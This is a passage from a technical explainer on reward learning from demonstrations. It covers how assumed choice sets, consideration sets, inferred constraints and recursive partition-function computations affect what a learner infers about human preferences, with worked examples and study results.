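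In the worst case, an overestimated set includes an option that beats the demonstration under the true reward, so the learner rules out the true reward and can become certain of a wrong one. With an underestimated set, the learner at worst learns nothing. It never rules out the true reward, because a demonstration that beats every option in the actual set also beats every option in any subset of it.

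A learner could avoid guessing the choice set by waiting until the person has shown all their options. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this takes too long, since people teaching a task rarely demonstrate their worst option. If a user can either tilt a mug or flip it over, and β = 5, the probability of seeing a flip within 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent.

Their algorithm instead generates alternatives from each demonstration, in three ways:

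- It deforms the trajectory with random noise, as if the person had made small slips.
- It searches for a trajectory close to the demonstration that needs less input, by minimising the squared distance to it plus a penalty on the total size of the joystick commands.
- It searches for a nearby trajectory with steadier input, by penalising changes from one command to the next.

The learner applies the ordinary Boltzmann formula to an assumed choice set made up of the demonstrations and these alternatives. The idea is that the person could have done something sloppier or simpler but made the effort not to.

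In simulations, Jonnavittula and Losey compared their method with one that knew the actual choice set, one that assumed the person could demonstrate anything, and one that used only the noisy deformations. The simulated people were limited in each of four tasks. In one, the person steered a point around lava but could see only a short distance. In two others, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, the person could change their input only every so often. In the last, the person guided three race cars through obstacles while controlling one at a time. Across people with different values of β, the learner that assumed every trajectory was possible was overconfident, and both learners with small sets were too cautious. They report that their full method recovered what the simulated person wanted from these imperfect demonstrations.

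They also ran a study in which ten students used a two-axis joystick to control a seven-joint robot arm. In each of three tasks, something prevented the students from demonstrating the desired behaviour. They had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion, and carry coffee with an arm that tilted the cup whenever it moved across the table. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task.

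The learner that assumed people could demonstrate anything reproduced their flawed behaviour. The learner with only noisy deformations did not fully infer what people intended. The full method came closest to the true reward weights and had low regret, and the students rated it significantly higher in a survey about how well the robot had learned and whether they would trust and use it.

This supports the method for the situation it was designed for. But the researchers made sure that the students couldn't succeed in any of the three tasks, which favored a method that assumes the person meant something better than they showed. The study had no task in which the demonstration was exactly what the person wanted. Jonnavittula and Losey also point out that generating the alternatives requires tuning, which may depend on the environment.

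The noisy alternatives are still in use. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains a reward model to score each demonstration above smooth random perturbations of it, assuming that demonstrations are nearly optimal. When a person corrects part of the robot's motion, the model is trained to score the correction above both the robot's original motion and perturbations of the correction.

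### Should a designer err large or small?

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because regret tended to be negative in A2 and a larger set makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey instead recommend a small set, because it never leads a learner to commit to a wrong reward. They cite the earlier paper but don't discuss its finding that small sets lead to overconfidence.

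The papers conflict less on regret than their advice implies. A set that is too small always falls in class A1, where Freedman and colleagues measured a mean regret of 0.04. A set that is too large falls in class A2 (mean regret −0.04) if the person could have given the best demonstration, and in class B2 (mean regret 0.228) if they couldn't. Jonnavittula and Losey study people with a joystick or limited vision, who can't give the best demonstration, so the relevant comparison for them is between A1 and B2. Freedman and colleagues also found lower regret with the small set in that comparison.

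The case for assuming a large choice set when the person is capable is weaker than it looks. The 0.04 advantage in A2 has a standard error of about 0.10. Also, if a learner's model of the person is completely correct and the true reward is drawn from the learner's prior, no other choice set can give it better plans on average. So a wrong set could truly improve plans in these experiments only because the learner was wrong about something else, such as expecting noise from a simulated person who never made mistakes.

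A better reason to use a large set is that it prevents B3. A set of everything the person could have done includes the options they rejected, which keep the learner from updating as strongly in the wrong direction. In the peanut example with three packs, listing all of them left the learner at 0.50, whereas listing only the cheap and flashy packs took it to 0.27. But listing only the flashy pack also left it at 0.50, because that set leaves out the overlooked better option, which a large set includes and offsets with worse ones.

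The offsetting works only if the extra options are balanced. When the person is clumsy, most feasible trajectories are better than the demonstration, and a learner that assumes the person could have chosen any of them will conclude that the person wants to spill coffee. When the person is skilled, generated alternatives have the opposite problem. Someone who tilts a cup to pour a little milk has done exactly what they wanted. If every alternative spills more, a learner whose only feature is the amount spilled will infer that they wanted to keep the cup upright. Including level cups in the set would correct this, because the person could easily have held the cup level but chose to tilt it.

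Small sets carry a second risk that the noise-free analysis excludes. Jonnavittula and Losey's guarantee applies when the person could have produced every alternative in the assumed set. A random deformation of a shaky trajectory may be smoother than anything the person can do with a joystick. The assumed set then contains a better option that the person lacked and omits many worse ones they had, as in B3.

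So a designer needs to know whether the person could have done better but chose not to. Freedman and colleagues propose that the robot look for demonstrations that seem unrealistic given its assumed choice set, and then check the set with the person. In the coffee example, the robot would ask the user whether they could have kept the cup upright.

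## Can the alternatives be inferred from behaviour?

A learner can't ask the person about their options if the demonstrations are old recordings. It can instead treat the choice set as a second unknown and average over the possibilities. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, credit this idea to the economist Charles Manski, who published it in 1977. In the two-stage model, the person first arrives at a consideration set, the options they noticed and weighed, and then chooses from it:

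P(c | θ) = Σ π(S) P(c | θ, S), summed over the sets S that contain c

Here π(S) is the probability that the person considered exactly the options in S. If the second stage is a Boltzmann model, every S has its own partition function.

### Noticing the hill road half the time

In the drive to work, suppose the driver always has the two flat roads d and f in mind but notices the hill road e only half the time. Under hypothesis 1 (only distance matters), the probability of taking d is the average of 0.88 and 0.26, or 0.57. Under hypothesis 2 (the driver also dislikes hills), it is the average of 0.88 and 0.79, or 0.83. One drive along d raises the posterior on hypothesis 2 to 0.59, whereas it would raise it to 0.75 if the driver always noticed e. The drive also lowers the probability that the driver noticed e from 0.50 to 0.37, because a driver who saw this shorter road might well have taken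 it.

The effect of further drives depends on how the driver's attention works. If the driver notices e with probability one half, independently each morning, five drives along d raise the posterior probability that they dislike hills to 0.87. If the driver instead either knows the road or has never heard of it, five drives raise it only to 0.61, and after a hundred it is back at 0.50. Even a driver who dislikes hills would take e on about 11 percent of mornings if they knew of it, so a hundred drives without it suggest that they don't know of it, in which case the drives are no evidence about whether they dislike hills.

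The sum is short here because only two sets matter. In general, 2^(k−1) subsets of k options contain the chosen one, so the sum for a space of trajectories is too long to write out without strong assumptions about π.

### Inattention or dislike?

The calculation above took the noticing rate as given, but estimating it from the same choices is harder. A driver who doesn't mind hills but notices e on half of all mornings takes d 57 percent of the time, e 35 percent and f 8 percent. A driver who notices every road, and for whom a hill lowers a road's reward by 1.48, takes the three roads in the same proportions, so observing more ordinary mornings cannot distinguish the two drivers.

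Changing the roads might distinguish the inattentive driver from the hill-averse one. If the hill road were only 1 km long, the inattentive driver would take it 47 percent of the time, since they can't take it on mornings when they don't notice it, and the hill-averse driver would take it 80 percent of the time. But this test assumes the Boltzmann formula. Someone who notices every road but finds the hill unbearable on half of all mornings, perhaps because of ice, would behave just like the inattentive driver. Economists have therefore looked for conditions under which choices reveal inattention without assuming a particular formula.

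Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, infer what a person prefers and how often they notice each option from how their choices change when options are removed. In their model, a person notices each option with a fixed probability, takes the best one they noticed, and does nothing if they noticed none. Suppose a driver prefers road e to road d but notices e on 30 percent of mornings and d on 90 percent. With both roads open, the driver takes e 30 percent of the time, takes d 63 percent of the time, and otherwise stays at home. Closing each road in turn shows that the driver prefers e, even though they take d about twice as often. If d closes, the driver still takes e 30 percent of the time, because they already took e whenever they noticed it. If e closes, the driver takes d 90 percent of the time. A Boltzmann model that treats staying at home as a third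 option, fitted to the choices made with both roads open, predicts that closing d raises the share for e to 81 percent.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that choice frequencies determine both the preference order and all the noticing probabilities, provided the researcher observes choices from every menu. Three routes make seven menus, and twenty make more than a million. The proof also assumes that the noticing probabilities are the same in every menu. If they can vary freely, the model fits any data, so we learn nothing from fitting it. The model has no Boltzmann noise in its second stage. If a person sometimes picked a worse road over a better one they had noticed, they would take the better road more often after the worse one closed, and the simple test would fail.

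Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use changes in price instead. In the Boltzmann model and other standard models where people consider every option, a small rise in the price of A increases demand for B by as much as the same rise in the price of B increases demand for A. Limited attention can break this symmetry. Suppose people keep their current insurance plan, the default, until it becomes bad enough that they look at the others. A rise in the default's price then makes some people start looking, but a rise in the price of a plan they have never looked at does not.

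If μ is the probability of looking around, s_j the share choosing plan j, s_0 the share keeping the default, and p_j and p_0 their prices, then

d log μ / dp_0 = (∂s_j/∂p_0 − ∂s_0/∂p_j) / s_j

For example, suppose plan j has a 20 percent share. That share rises at a rate of 5 points per unit increase in the default's price, while the default's share rises at only 3 points per unit increase in j's price. Dividing the 2-point difference by 20 gives a 10 percent increase in the chance of looking around per unit increase in the default's price.

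This gives the change in attention but not its level. To get the level, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume either that everyone considers the other options when the default becomes extremely expensive, or that μ follows a logistic curve, in which case two default prices are enough. They also assume that hidden influences on attention are unrelated to hidden influences on preference. The method detects no inattention if attention doesn't depend on the attributes of the options, as with the driver who notices e half the time however long it is.

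According to Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, Barseghyan and colleagues (2021) place no restriction on how consideration sets form and allow attention to be related to preference. Under these weaker assumptions, the data narrow preferences to a range of possibilities instead of a single answer.

### An experiment with known consideration sets

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their method on 149 Yale students. Each made 50 choices from random subsets of ten items sold at the university bookstore, with random prices. The students had $25 to spend, and one of their choices was carried out for real. The researchers made expensive items more likely to appear on the screen. They then estimated how price affected the students' choices, with and without using data on which items had appeared.

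| Assumption about the choice set | Effect of $1 on an item's value | Effect of $1 on its chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items | −0.054 | none |
| The items actually shown | −0.173 | 0.15 (set by the researchers) |
| Inferred, by maximum likelihood | −0.196 | 0.137 |
| Inferred, by matching the asymmetries | −0.157 | 0.133 |

When the model assumed that students chose from all ten items, it estimated their dislike of high prices at less than a third of its real strength. Expensive items were shown more often, so students bought them more often, which made price appear to hardly matter. Both methods that inferred the choice sets gave estimates close to the one based on the items actually shown.

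This is good evidence that the inference can work on real human choices, but the conditions were favourable. Each item appeared independently, with a probability that followed the logistic curve the method assumes. Prices varied at random, and there were 7,450 choices, far more data than a learner has with five recorded trajectories from one room. Even so, some estimates were imprecise. The maximum-likelihood estimate of one rarely shown item's value was 1.47 with a standard error of 0.54, compared with 0.37 when the model was given the items on the screen.

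### Removing trajectories from the set

The method of Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needs fewer demonstrations because it assumes that the reward is already known. The learner looks only for constraints, which here can be states, actions or features that the person had to avoid. If C is the set of trajectories that the constraints leave, the probability of n independent demonstrations is

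P(c₁, …, cₙ | C) = exp(r(c₁) + … + r(cₙ)) / Z(C)ⁿ

as long as all of them are in C. The numerator is fixed, so the best constraint is the one that reduces Z the most without ruling out a demonstration. If the removed trajectories had a total probability of m, Z shrinks to (1 − m) times its old value, and the demonstrations become (1 − m)⁻ⁿ times likelier. With m = 0.3 and n = 10, that is a factor of about 35. In the drive to work, a driver who cares only about distance would take the hill road 71 percent of the time, so ten drives along d are about 200,000 times likelier if the road is closed.

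But removing any trajectory that nobody demonstrated makes the data more probable. With no limit on the possible constraints, the best answer is always to forbid everything the person didn't do. Scobee and Sastry mention two ways to prevent this: restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising the number of constraints, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* includes in its version of the objective. They themselves add constraints one at a time and stop early:

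1. Compute the share of trajectories that would touch each state, action or feature at least once, under the current model.
2. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Forbid the remaining candidate with the largest share.
4. Recompute the shares and repeat, until the next constraint would improve the fit by no more than a threshold.

This greedy search doesn't always find the best combination of constraints, but Scobee and Sastry prove that its first two steps remove at least 75 percent of the probability that the best pair would remove. For any number of steps, the guarantee is at least 63 percent.

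The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model's predictions. Removing a share m of the probability lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − m), so the threshold of 0.1 means that the algorithm stops when no candidate would remove more than about 9.5 percent of the remaining probability. This rule ignores the number of demonstrations, so the algorithm is quick to forbid things when it has little data. If the driver takes d every time, the algorithm first forbids e. Road f then has 12 percent of the remaining probability, so the algorithm forbids it too. But a driver who was free to use f, but not e, would take d ten times in a row 28 percent of the time.

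### How well does constraint inference work?

Scobee and Sastry simulated 100 demonstrations in a nine-by-nine grid, where the aim was to reach a goal by a short route. The algorithm correctly found a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action and then a forbidden state. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because nobody heading for the goal would make that move anyway. It inferred more false constraints when the threshold was lower and fewer when it had more demonstrations.

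They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle in the middle of the floor, and divided the floor into one-foot squares. The algorithm detected the obstacle. It forbade only some of the obstacle's squares, but these made the others unlikely to be visited. It also forbade three empty squares. Finding the rest of the obstacle would have required a lower threshold, which could have forbidden more empty squares.

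The method depends on every demonstration respecting the constraint. If one volunteer in a hundred steps on a forbidden square, the algorithm can no longer forbid that square. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* relaxes this requirement for random transitions by letting a constraint allow some probability of entering a forbidden state. The learner sets this allowance as low as it can without ruling out any demonstration, and computes the gain from every candidate constraint in a single backward pass. In a simulation with 100 demonstrations, each move had a 10 percent chance of slipping in a random direction. The fifth constraint the learner picked was still correct, but the sixth was wrong and lay at the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited. The experiment fixed the allowance at 25 percent everywhere, so it didn't test whether the method can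 estimate a person's tolerance for risk.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* drops the assumption that the reward is known, and assumes several groups of demonstrators who have different reward weights but are subject to the same constraints. The algorithm estimates how likely each trajectory is to belong to each group, adjusts each group's weights, and then adds constraints greedily. In the main experiment, 20 simulated demonstrations came from two kinds of traveller, one who liked grass and one who liked rocks, and neither could enter water.

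On a five-by-five grid, the error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the 2021 method and 0.36 for one based on neural networks. If each square counts as either forbidden or allowed, 0.027 is less than one wrong square out of 25, and 0.25 is about six. Grouping the travellers can't explain much of this improvement, because in a separate test over 50 random sets of demonstrations, the same algorithm had an error of 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two, a difference well within the variation between runs. The improvement more likely comes from fitting reward weights at all. The algorithm still put walls on ordinary squares that neither kind of traveller had visited.

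### Inferring a person's plans

Constraints shorten the list of alternatives, but the alternatives can also be of a different kind, such as multi-step plans rather than single movements. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone crossing a city chooses between walking, public transport and a taxi, not among all the movements their body could make. Reinforcement learning researchers call such plans "options", but "plans" avoids confusion with the options in a choice set.

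In one model, the person chooses with a softmax among single actions and longer plans, and the value of each option accounts for noise in later choices. The recording contains only the actions, so if a driver goes north twice and then west, this could be three separate decisions or one plan to drive to work. The learner therefore adds up the probabilities of all the ways of dividing the recorded trajectory into single actions and plans.

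Cundy and Filan tested this on a simulated taxi driver in a five-by-five grid. The driver had plans for reaching a few squares near the places where passengers wait, but not for reaching those places themselves, so it took detours. A learner that knew these plans stayed confident in the true reward. A learner that assumed the driver chose single actions mistook the detours for preferences, and became more certain with every trajectory that the true reward was wrong.

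The learner then had to infer the plans along with the reward. After five trajectories, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the learner that ignored plans. But its prior allowed at most three plans, each leading to one of 16 squares, so there were only 697 possible sets. Without these limits, there are far too many sets to enumerate. A fixed plan assigns one action to every state, so with four directions and 25 squares there are more than a quadrillion plans, and the number of sets of plans is 2 to that power. The number of ways to divide a trajectory also grows exponentially with its length.

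Cundy and Filan also applied the model to Wikispeedia, a game in which players click from one Wikipedia article to another through links. The learner saw a player's first few clicks and had to tell the player's real target from a random article equally far away. Adding plans raised accuracy from 62 to 66 percent. Cundy and Filan assumed these plans instead of inferring them. They assumed that players knew how to reach the pages that appeared most often in past games, and about 150 such pages fitted best. They say that their inference method would not scale to that many plans.

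### Forbidden, disliked or unnoticed?

Giving an option a penalty h multiplies its exponential by exp(−h), so as h grows its contribution to Z approaches zero, as if the option had been removed. Behaviour then does little to distinguish a heavily penalised option from a missing one. In the hill road example, if the driver's penalty for hills is 6 instead of 3, ten drives along d are only 1.06 times as likely with the road closed as with it open. Favouring "closed" by 20 to 1 would take about 500 drives, all of them on the flat roads. With a penalty of 10, it would take more than 27,000.

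*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Constraint inference algorithms therefore usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. A method that learns both needs another rule to separate them. The 2026 multi-objective work uses the threshold, and warns that setting it too low marks as forbidden squares that the travellers "simply disliked". The gradient can't correct this mistake. Once a type of terrain is completely forbidden, it appears in neither the demonstrations nor the model's expected features, so its weight stops changing.

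Inattention is a third explanation, and a constraint learner cannot represent it. If a shopper is known to want value but never notices the cheap peanuts, the learner would infer that the cheap peanuts are forbidden. That constraint predicts the shopper's purchases very well, but a robot that shopped by it would never buy the cheap peanuts, even though they are the better choice.

The three explanations lead to different advice when conditions change. If flooding makes the shortest flat route 12 km long, a driver with a hill penalty of 6 should take the hill road, since its total of 3 + 6 = 9 is less than 12. If the hill road is closed, the driver should take the detour. A driver who doesn't mind hills but has never heard of the hill road would have been better off using it even before the flooding.

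Observing the same people before and after a change helps only partly. Scobee and Sastry first learned the reward from people walking through the empty space, so they could attribute any new avoidance to the obstacle added later. Their algorithm would have treated in much the same way a wet patch that people could cross but preferred not to.

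## When can the sum over all trajectories be computed exactly?

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm picks its next constraint using the share of all trajectories that touch each square, and a learner that adjusts reward weights needs the average features of all trajectories. Neither can get these numbers by listing trajectories one at a time, because with k actions in every state there are k^T trajectories of T steps. In the Pittsburgh road model of Ziebart and colleagues, a road segment has three exits on average, so a trip of a hundred segments could follow roughly 3^100, or 5 × 10^47, trajectories.

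But many trajectories pass through the same states, and the possible continuations from a state don't depend on how the driver got there. A learner can therefore sum over the continuations once per state and reuse the total.

### The backward and forward passes

*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) uses a road network small enough to check by hand. A driver goes from junction 1 to junction 4, and the reward of each road is minus its length (in kilometres, say). β is 1 from here on unless stated otherwise.

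| Road | Length | exp(reward) | Probability of taking it from its first junction | Expected uses per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, direct | 2 km | 0.1353 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
| 1 to 4, long way | 6 km | 0.0025 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 km | 0.3679 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 km | 0.1353 | 0.731 | 0.242 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.5 km | 0.2231 | 0.269 | 0.089 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.5 km | 0.2231 | 1 | 0.089 |

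Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(return) over all trajectories from junction s to the destination. The backward pass starts at the destination and works towards the start. At each junction, it multiplies the exponential of each outgoing road by the Z of the junction that the road leads to, and adds the results:

1. Z(4) = 1, because the trip is over.
2. Z(3) = 0.2231 × Z(4) = 0.2231
3. Z(2) = 0.1353 × Z(4) + 0.2231 × Z(3) = 0.1851
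4. Z(1) = (0.1353 + 0.0025) × Z(4) + 0.3679 × Z(2) = 0.2059

Z(1) is the partition function. The network has only four routes, of 2, 3, 4 and 6 km, and summing exp(−length) over them also gives 0.2059. The soft value of each junction s is log Z(s).

The probability of taking a road is the road's contribution to Z at the junction where it starts, divided by that Z. At junction 1, the road to junction 2 contributes 0.0681 of the 0.2059, so the driver takes it with probability 0.331. The forward pass then starts with one driver at junction 1 and splits that driver among the roads according to these probabilities. Junction 2 gets 0.331 of a driver, and 0.269 of that, or 0.089 of a driver, goes on to junction 3.

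Multiplying each road's expected uses by its features and adding the results gives the expected feature counts, here 2.47 km and 1.42 roads per trip. Suppose a recorded driver went from 1 to 2 to 4, which is 3 km and two roads. The gradient is the recorded features minus the expected ones, or +0.53 for length and +0.58 for the number of roads. Ziebart and colleagues included a similar penalty for each segment in their taxi model, and its learned value was equivalent to 1.4 seconds of driving.

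Each pass does one multiplication per road, so the computation grows with the number of roads, not the number of routes. For trips of up to a hundred segments, repeating the backward step for each segment takes 90 million multiplications on Pittsburgh's 900,000 turns. If transitions are random, each action can lead to several states, and the computation for a gradient step is at most proportional to S²AL for S states, A actions and trajectories of up to L steps. The learner has to repeat both passes whenever the weights change, and Z also depends on the destination. Zimmermann and Frejinger describe a shortcut for road networks that solves a single system of equations for all destinations.

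A direct implementation can fail on long trips because the numbers become too small to store. A trip of 400 segments with a reward of −2 each contributes exp(−800), which standard floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The usual remedy is to store logarithms, subtract the largest exponent before summing the exponentials, and add it back after taking the logarithm of the sum.

### Loops

Zimmermann and Frejinger then add a 1 km road from junction 3 back to junction 1. The driver can now circle through junctions 1, 2 and 3 any number of times, so there are infinitely many trajectories, and the backward pass has no last junction to start from.

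The sum is still easy to compute in this network. A lap is 3.5 km long, so each lap multiplies a trajectory's exponential by exp(−3.5), or 0.030. Z is therefore 0.2059 × (1 + 0.030 + 0.030² + …), which equals 0.2059 / (1 − 0.030), or 0.2123. About 97 percent of the probability stays on the four routes without a loop, and trajectories with two or more laps get 0.09 percent.

For a general network, we can write the same sum with a matrix. Let M contain exp(reward) for each road, with the first junction as the row and the second as the column, and zero where there is no road. Let z be the list of Z(s) for all junctions, and let b be 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere. Then

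z = Mz + b, so z = (I − M)⁻¹ b = b + Mb + M²b + …

where I is the identity matrix. The term Mⁿb collects all trajectories of exactly n steps. The series converges for every possible destination if and only if the spectral radius of M, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. In the network with the loop it is 0.31.

In transport research, this is the recursive logit model, which Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlström (2013) developed independently of Ziebart and colleagues, according to Zimmermann and Frejinger. To compute the sum, Ziebart and colleagues repeat the backward step a large fixed number of times, which leaves out longer trajectories, whereas Fosgerau and colleagues solve the linear system exactly. In the small network, six repetitions come within 0.1 percent of Z. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) notes that loops make the choice set infinite,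 but the odds between trajectories still follow the Boltzmann formula.

### Z can be infinite although every reward is negative

The sum is finite in the small network because there is only one loop and it is long. Suppose instead that a driver at a junction can leave with a reward of 0 or take either of two loops that return to the same junction, each with a reward of −0.5. There are 2ⁿ ways to drive n laps, each with a return of −0.5n, so together they add (2 exp(−0.5))ⁿ to Z. Since 2 exp(−0.5) is about 1.21, these terms grow with n, because each extra lap doubles the number of trajectories, which outweighs the lower return. The trajectories with twenty laps add about 48 to Z and those with fifty laps add more than 15,000, so the sum has no finite value.

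The sum is finite only if β times the reward of each loop is below −ln 2, or about −0.69. A loop reward of −0.5 therefore gives a finite sum at β = 2 but not at β = 1. Divergence is mainly a problem when demonstrators are noisy (low β) or when the penalty for each step is small. Even when the sum is finite, predictions near the limit are unrealistic. At β = 1 and a reward of −0.7 per loop, the model predicts that a driver circles about 145 times on average before leaving.

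The matrix equation can have a solution even when the sum diverges. In the example with rewards of −0.5, the equation z = 1.21z + 1 has the solution z = −4.7, although a sum of positive terms can't be negative. A program that solves the system therefore has to check the spectral radius, or at least the sign of the answer. A simpler check is whether every row of M adds up to less than 1. This guarantees a unique solution, but many usable networks fail it.

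Penalizing junctions with many exits would also help the sum converge. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* includes a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the number of exits. If the penalty is the full logarithm, each row of M sums to the average of the original exponentials instead of their total, so negative rewards are enough for convergence. But the penalty changes the base measure by lowering the weight of trajectories that pass many exits.

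Ziebart and colleagues point out that the best-fitting weights can't make Z infinite if every recorded trajectory reaches its destination. In the example with two loops, the model predicts an average of x / (1 − x) laps, where x is 2 exp(reward). If recorded drivers average half a lap, the fitted x is 1/3 and each loop has a reward of −1.79. The predicted average grows without bound as x approaches 1, so any finite recorded average gives a fitted x below 1, where Z is finite.

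### The search can still leave the permitted range

A learner may pass through weights for which Z is infinite on its way to the best-fitting weights. In the small network with the added road, fitting the same recorded trip from 1 to 2 to 4 raises the weights on both length and the number of roads. A gradient step larger than about 1.2 makes the total reward of the loop positive. Each extra lap then increases a trajectory's reward, so Z is infinite and the gradient for the next step is undefined.

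Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, simulated drivers on a standard test network who disliked distance but preferred high-capacity roads, and drew ten samples of 2,400 trips. The true weights gave a finite Z, but the search for the recursive logit weights failed on all ten samples because it reached weights for which no solution exists. Researchers have usually avoided this by including only attributes that people dislike and adding a large fixed penalty for U-turns, though Oyama notes that neither measure guarantees a solution.

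His remedy limits the number of steps. The value of a junction then depends on how many steps the driver has left, and the backward pass runs once for each remaining step. The choice set is finite, so Z is finite for any weights. With this limit, the search succeeded on all ten samples and recovered weights close to the true ones.

Oyama also used GPS records of 410 walks in the centre of Yokohama to measure whether pedestrians like streets with visible greenery. The unlimited model failed from all 41 starting points he tried. The limited model worked, and the unlimited model also worked when he used the limited model's estimates as a starting point.

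| Weight | All trajectories | Limited number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m of street | −0.318 | −0.266 |
| Extra for greenery, per 10 m | 0.054 | 0.049 |
| Crossing a road | −0.936 | −0.791 |
| Log-likelihood | −1743.8 | −1612.9 |

The weights differ between the two columns, but their ratios are nearly the same. In both, 100 m of green street is equivalent for a walker to about 82 or 83 m of ordinary street, and a crossing is equivalent to 29 or 30 m. The unlimited set includes many long detours that nobody takes, and fitting the model to their absence mostly scales up all the weights, as if people chose less noisily.

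The limited model also predicted held-out walks better, with an average log-likelihood of −3.71 per walk compared with −3.98. But Oyama set the limit using all the walks, including the held-out ones, which guaranteed that every walk he tested was in the choice set. When he set it from the training walks alone, an average of up to 22 percent of the held-out walks fell outside the set, depending on how tight the limit was. A model with a limit on steps can also still make implausible predictions. With two loops of reward −0.5 and a limit of twenty laps, Z is finite, but the model predicts that 90 percent of drivers circle at least ten times.

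### What did Snoswell and colleagues correct?

Recorded trajectories usually have different lengths, but according to *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021), earlier algorithms for the 2008 model required them all to have the same length. The paper's algorithm sums over all trajectories up to the length of the longest demonstration. For each step, it combines the total weight of the beginnings that lead to a state with the total weight of the endings that follow it.

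With discounting, the weight of an ending depends on when it starts, so the basic version handles each total length separately and its running time grows with L². Snoswell and colleagues use padding to make the running time grow with L instead. They add an artificial state with zero reward that the person can enter at any time but never leave, and extend every shorter trajectory with steps in that state until it has length L. On their test grids, padding made the algorithm about ten times faster with 16 squares and about a hundred times faster with 64.

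In this set a trajectory can end in any state, so the learner assumes that the person also chose when to stop. If we use this set for the small network without the loop, Z rises from 0.206 to 1.656, and the model predicts that 60 percent of drivers never leave junction 1. For trips with a known destination, the sum should include only the trajectories that end there.

The second correction concerns random transitions, for which Snoswell and colleagues prove that the published forward pass doesn't compute the expected features of the 2008 model. In their counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability. The forward pass then gives all states the same frequency whatever the rewards are, but the 2008 formula gives more weight to trajectories through high-reward states. Ziebart confirmed to them that the published algorithms are approximate.

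The error comes from combining two different assumptions about chance. The backward pass treats good luck as something a person can partly choose, while the forward pass uses the true transition probabilities. In the earlier gamble with a 1 percent chance of winning 10, both versions predict that 60 percent of people gamble. The published forward pass then predicts that 0.6 percent of people win, but the 2008 formula gives 59.6 percent. The corrected algorithm also gives 59.6 percent, so it is exact for the 2008 model, but that model wrongly assumes that people can partly choose their luck. In the counterexample, too, the real frequencies would be equal, since no action affects the next state.

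Still, a consistent gradient performed much better than an inconsistent one. Snoswell and colleagues compared the algorithms on a 16-square grid of slippery ice with 50 demonstrations, repeating the experiment 50 times. They measured how much value a planner loses by using the learned reward instead of the true one. The loss was 55 for the corrected algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 revision. They did not test maximum causal entropy, the natural comparison for a task with random transitions.

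The demonstrators in this experiment followed an optimal policy but reached the goal in only about 82 percent of attempts, because they sometimes slipped on the ice. When the researchers removed the failed attempts, the corrected algorithm's loss fell to zero. This fits the criticism that the 2008 formula treats a fall into a hole as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted.

They also trained the model on 13,551 taxi trips in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments, which took about eight hours on a 24-core machine. It predicted 5,808 other trips better than the shortest route did, whereas the 2008 algorithm did about as badly as random weights. Roads have deterministic transitions, so that algorithm's error in handling random transitions can't explain its poor result in Porto. Ziebart and colleagues' own model had predicted trips in Pittsburgh better than the fastest route did. The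 difference may come from how each implementation handled trip lengths and destinations.

### The taxi study's smaller choice set

Ziebart and colleagues limited the sum for Pittsburgh's road network to "reasonably good paths", but they could have computed it without this limit, because their algorithm also runs in polynomial time for all trajectories up to a fixed length. The limit saved time. The set of allowed paths stayed fixed as the weights changed, so the likelihood still had a single peak.

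But every trajectory outside the class has probability zero, so the danger depends on which trajectories the class leaves out. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers who chose among 15 routes, with a true weight of −2.00 on travel time, and fitted the Boltzmann model using shorter lists of routes. They added the chosen route to the list whenever it was missing.

| Routes on the list | Inferred weight of travel time |
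|---|---|
| 5 | 3.35 |
| 8 | 2.00 |
| 12 | −2.06 |
| All 15 | −2.15 |
| Recursive logit, no list | −2.15 |

With the two shortest lists, the search did not converge, and the learner estimated that people prefer long journeys. Some slower routes that travellers often used (seven with the shortest list, four with the next) were listed only when someone had chosen them, so in the data people took them every time they were available. A fixed class that contains all the recorded trips, like the one in the taxi study, avoids this error.

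Leaving out the last three routes did little harm because they were so slow that they contributed only 0.3 percent of Z. For the same reason, including them was harmless when Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers who never considered them, and recursive logit inferred −2.04. These are single samples from a toy network, and the extra routes were all bad. If travellers had overlooked a good route, the larger set would have caused the kind of error Freedman and colleagues found in their grids.

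### Where exact computation stops

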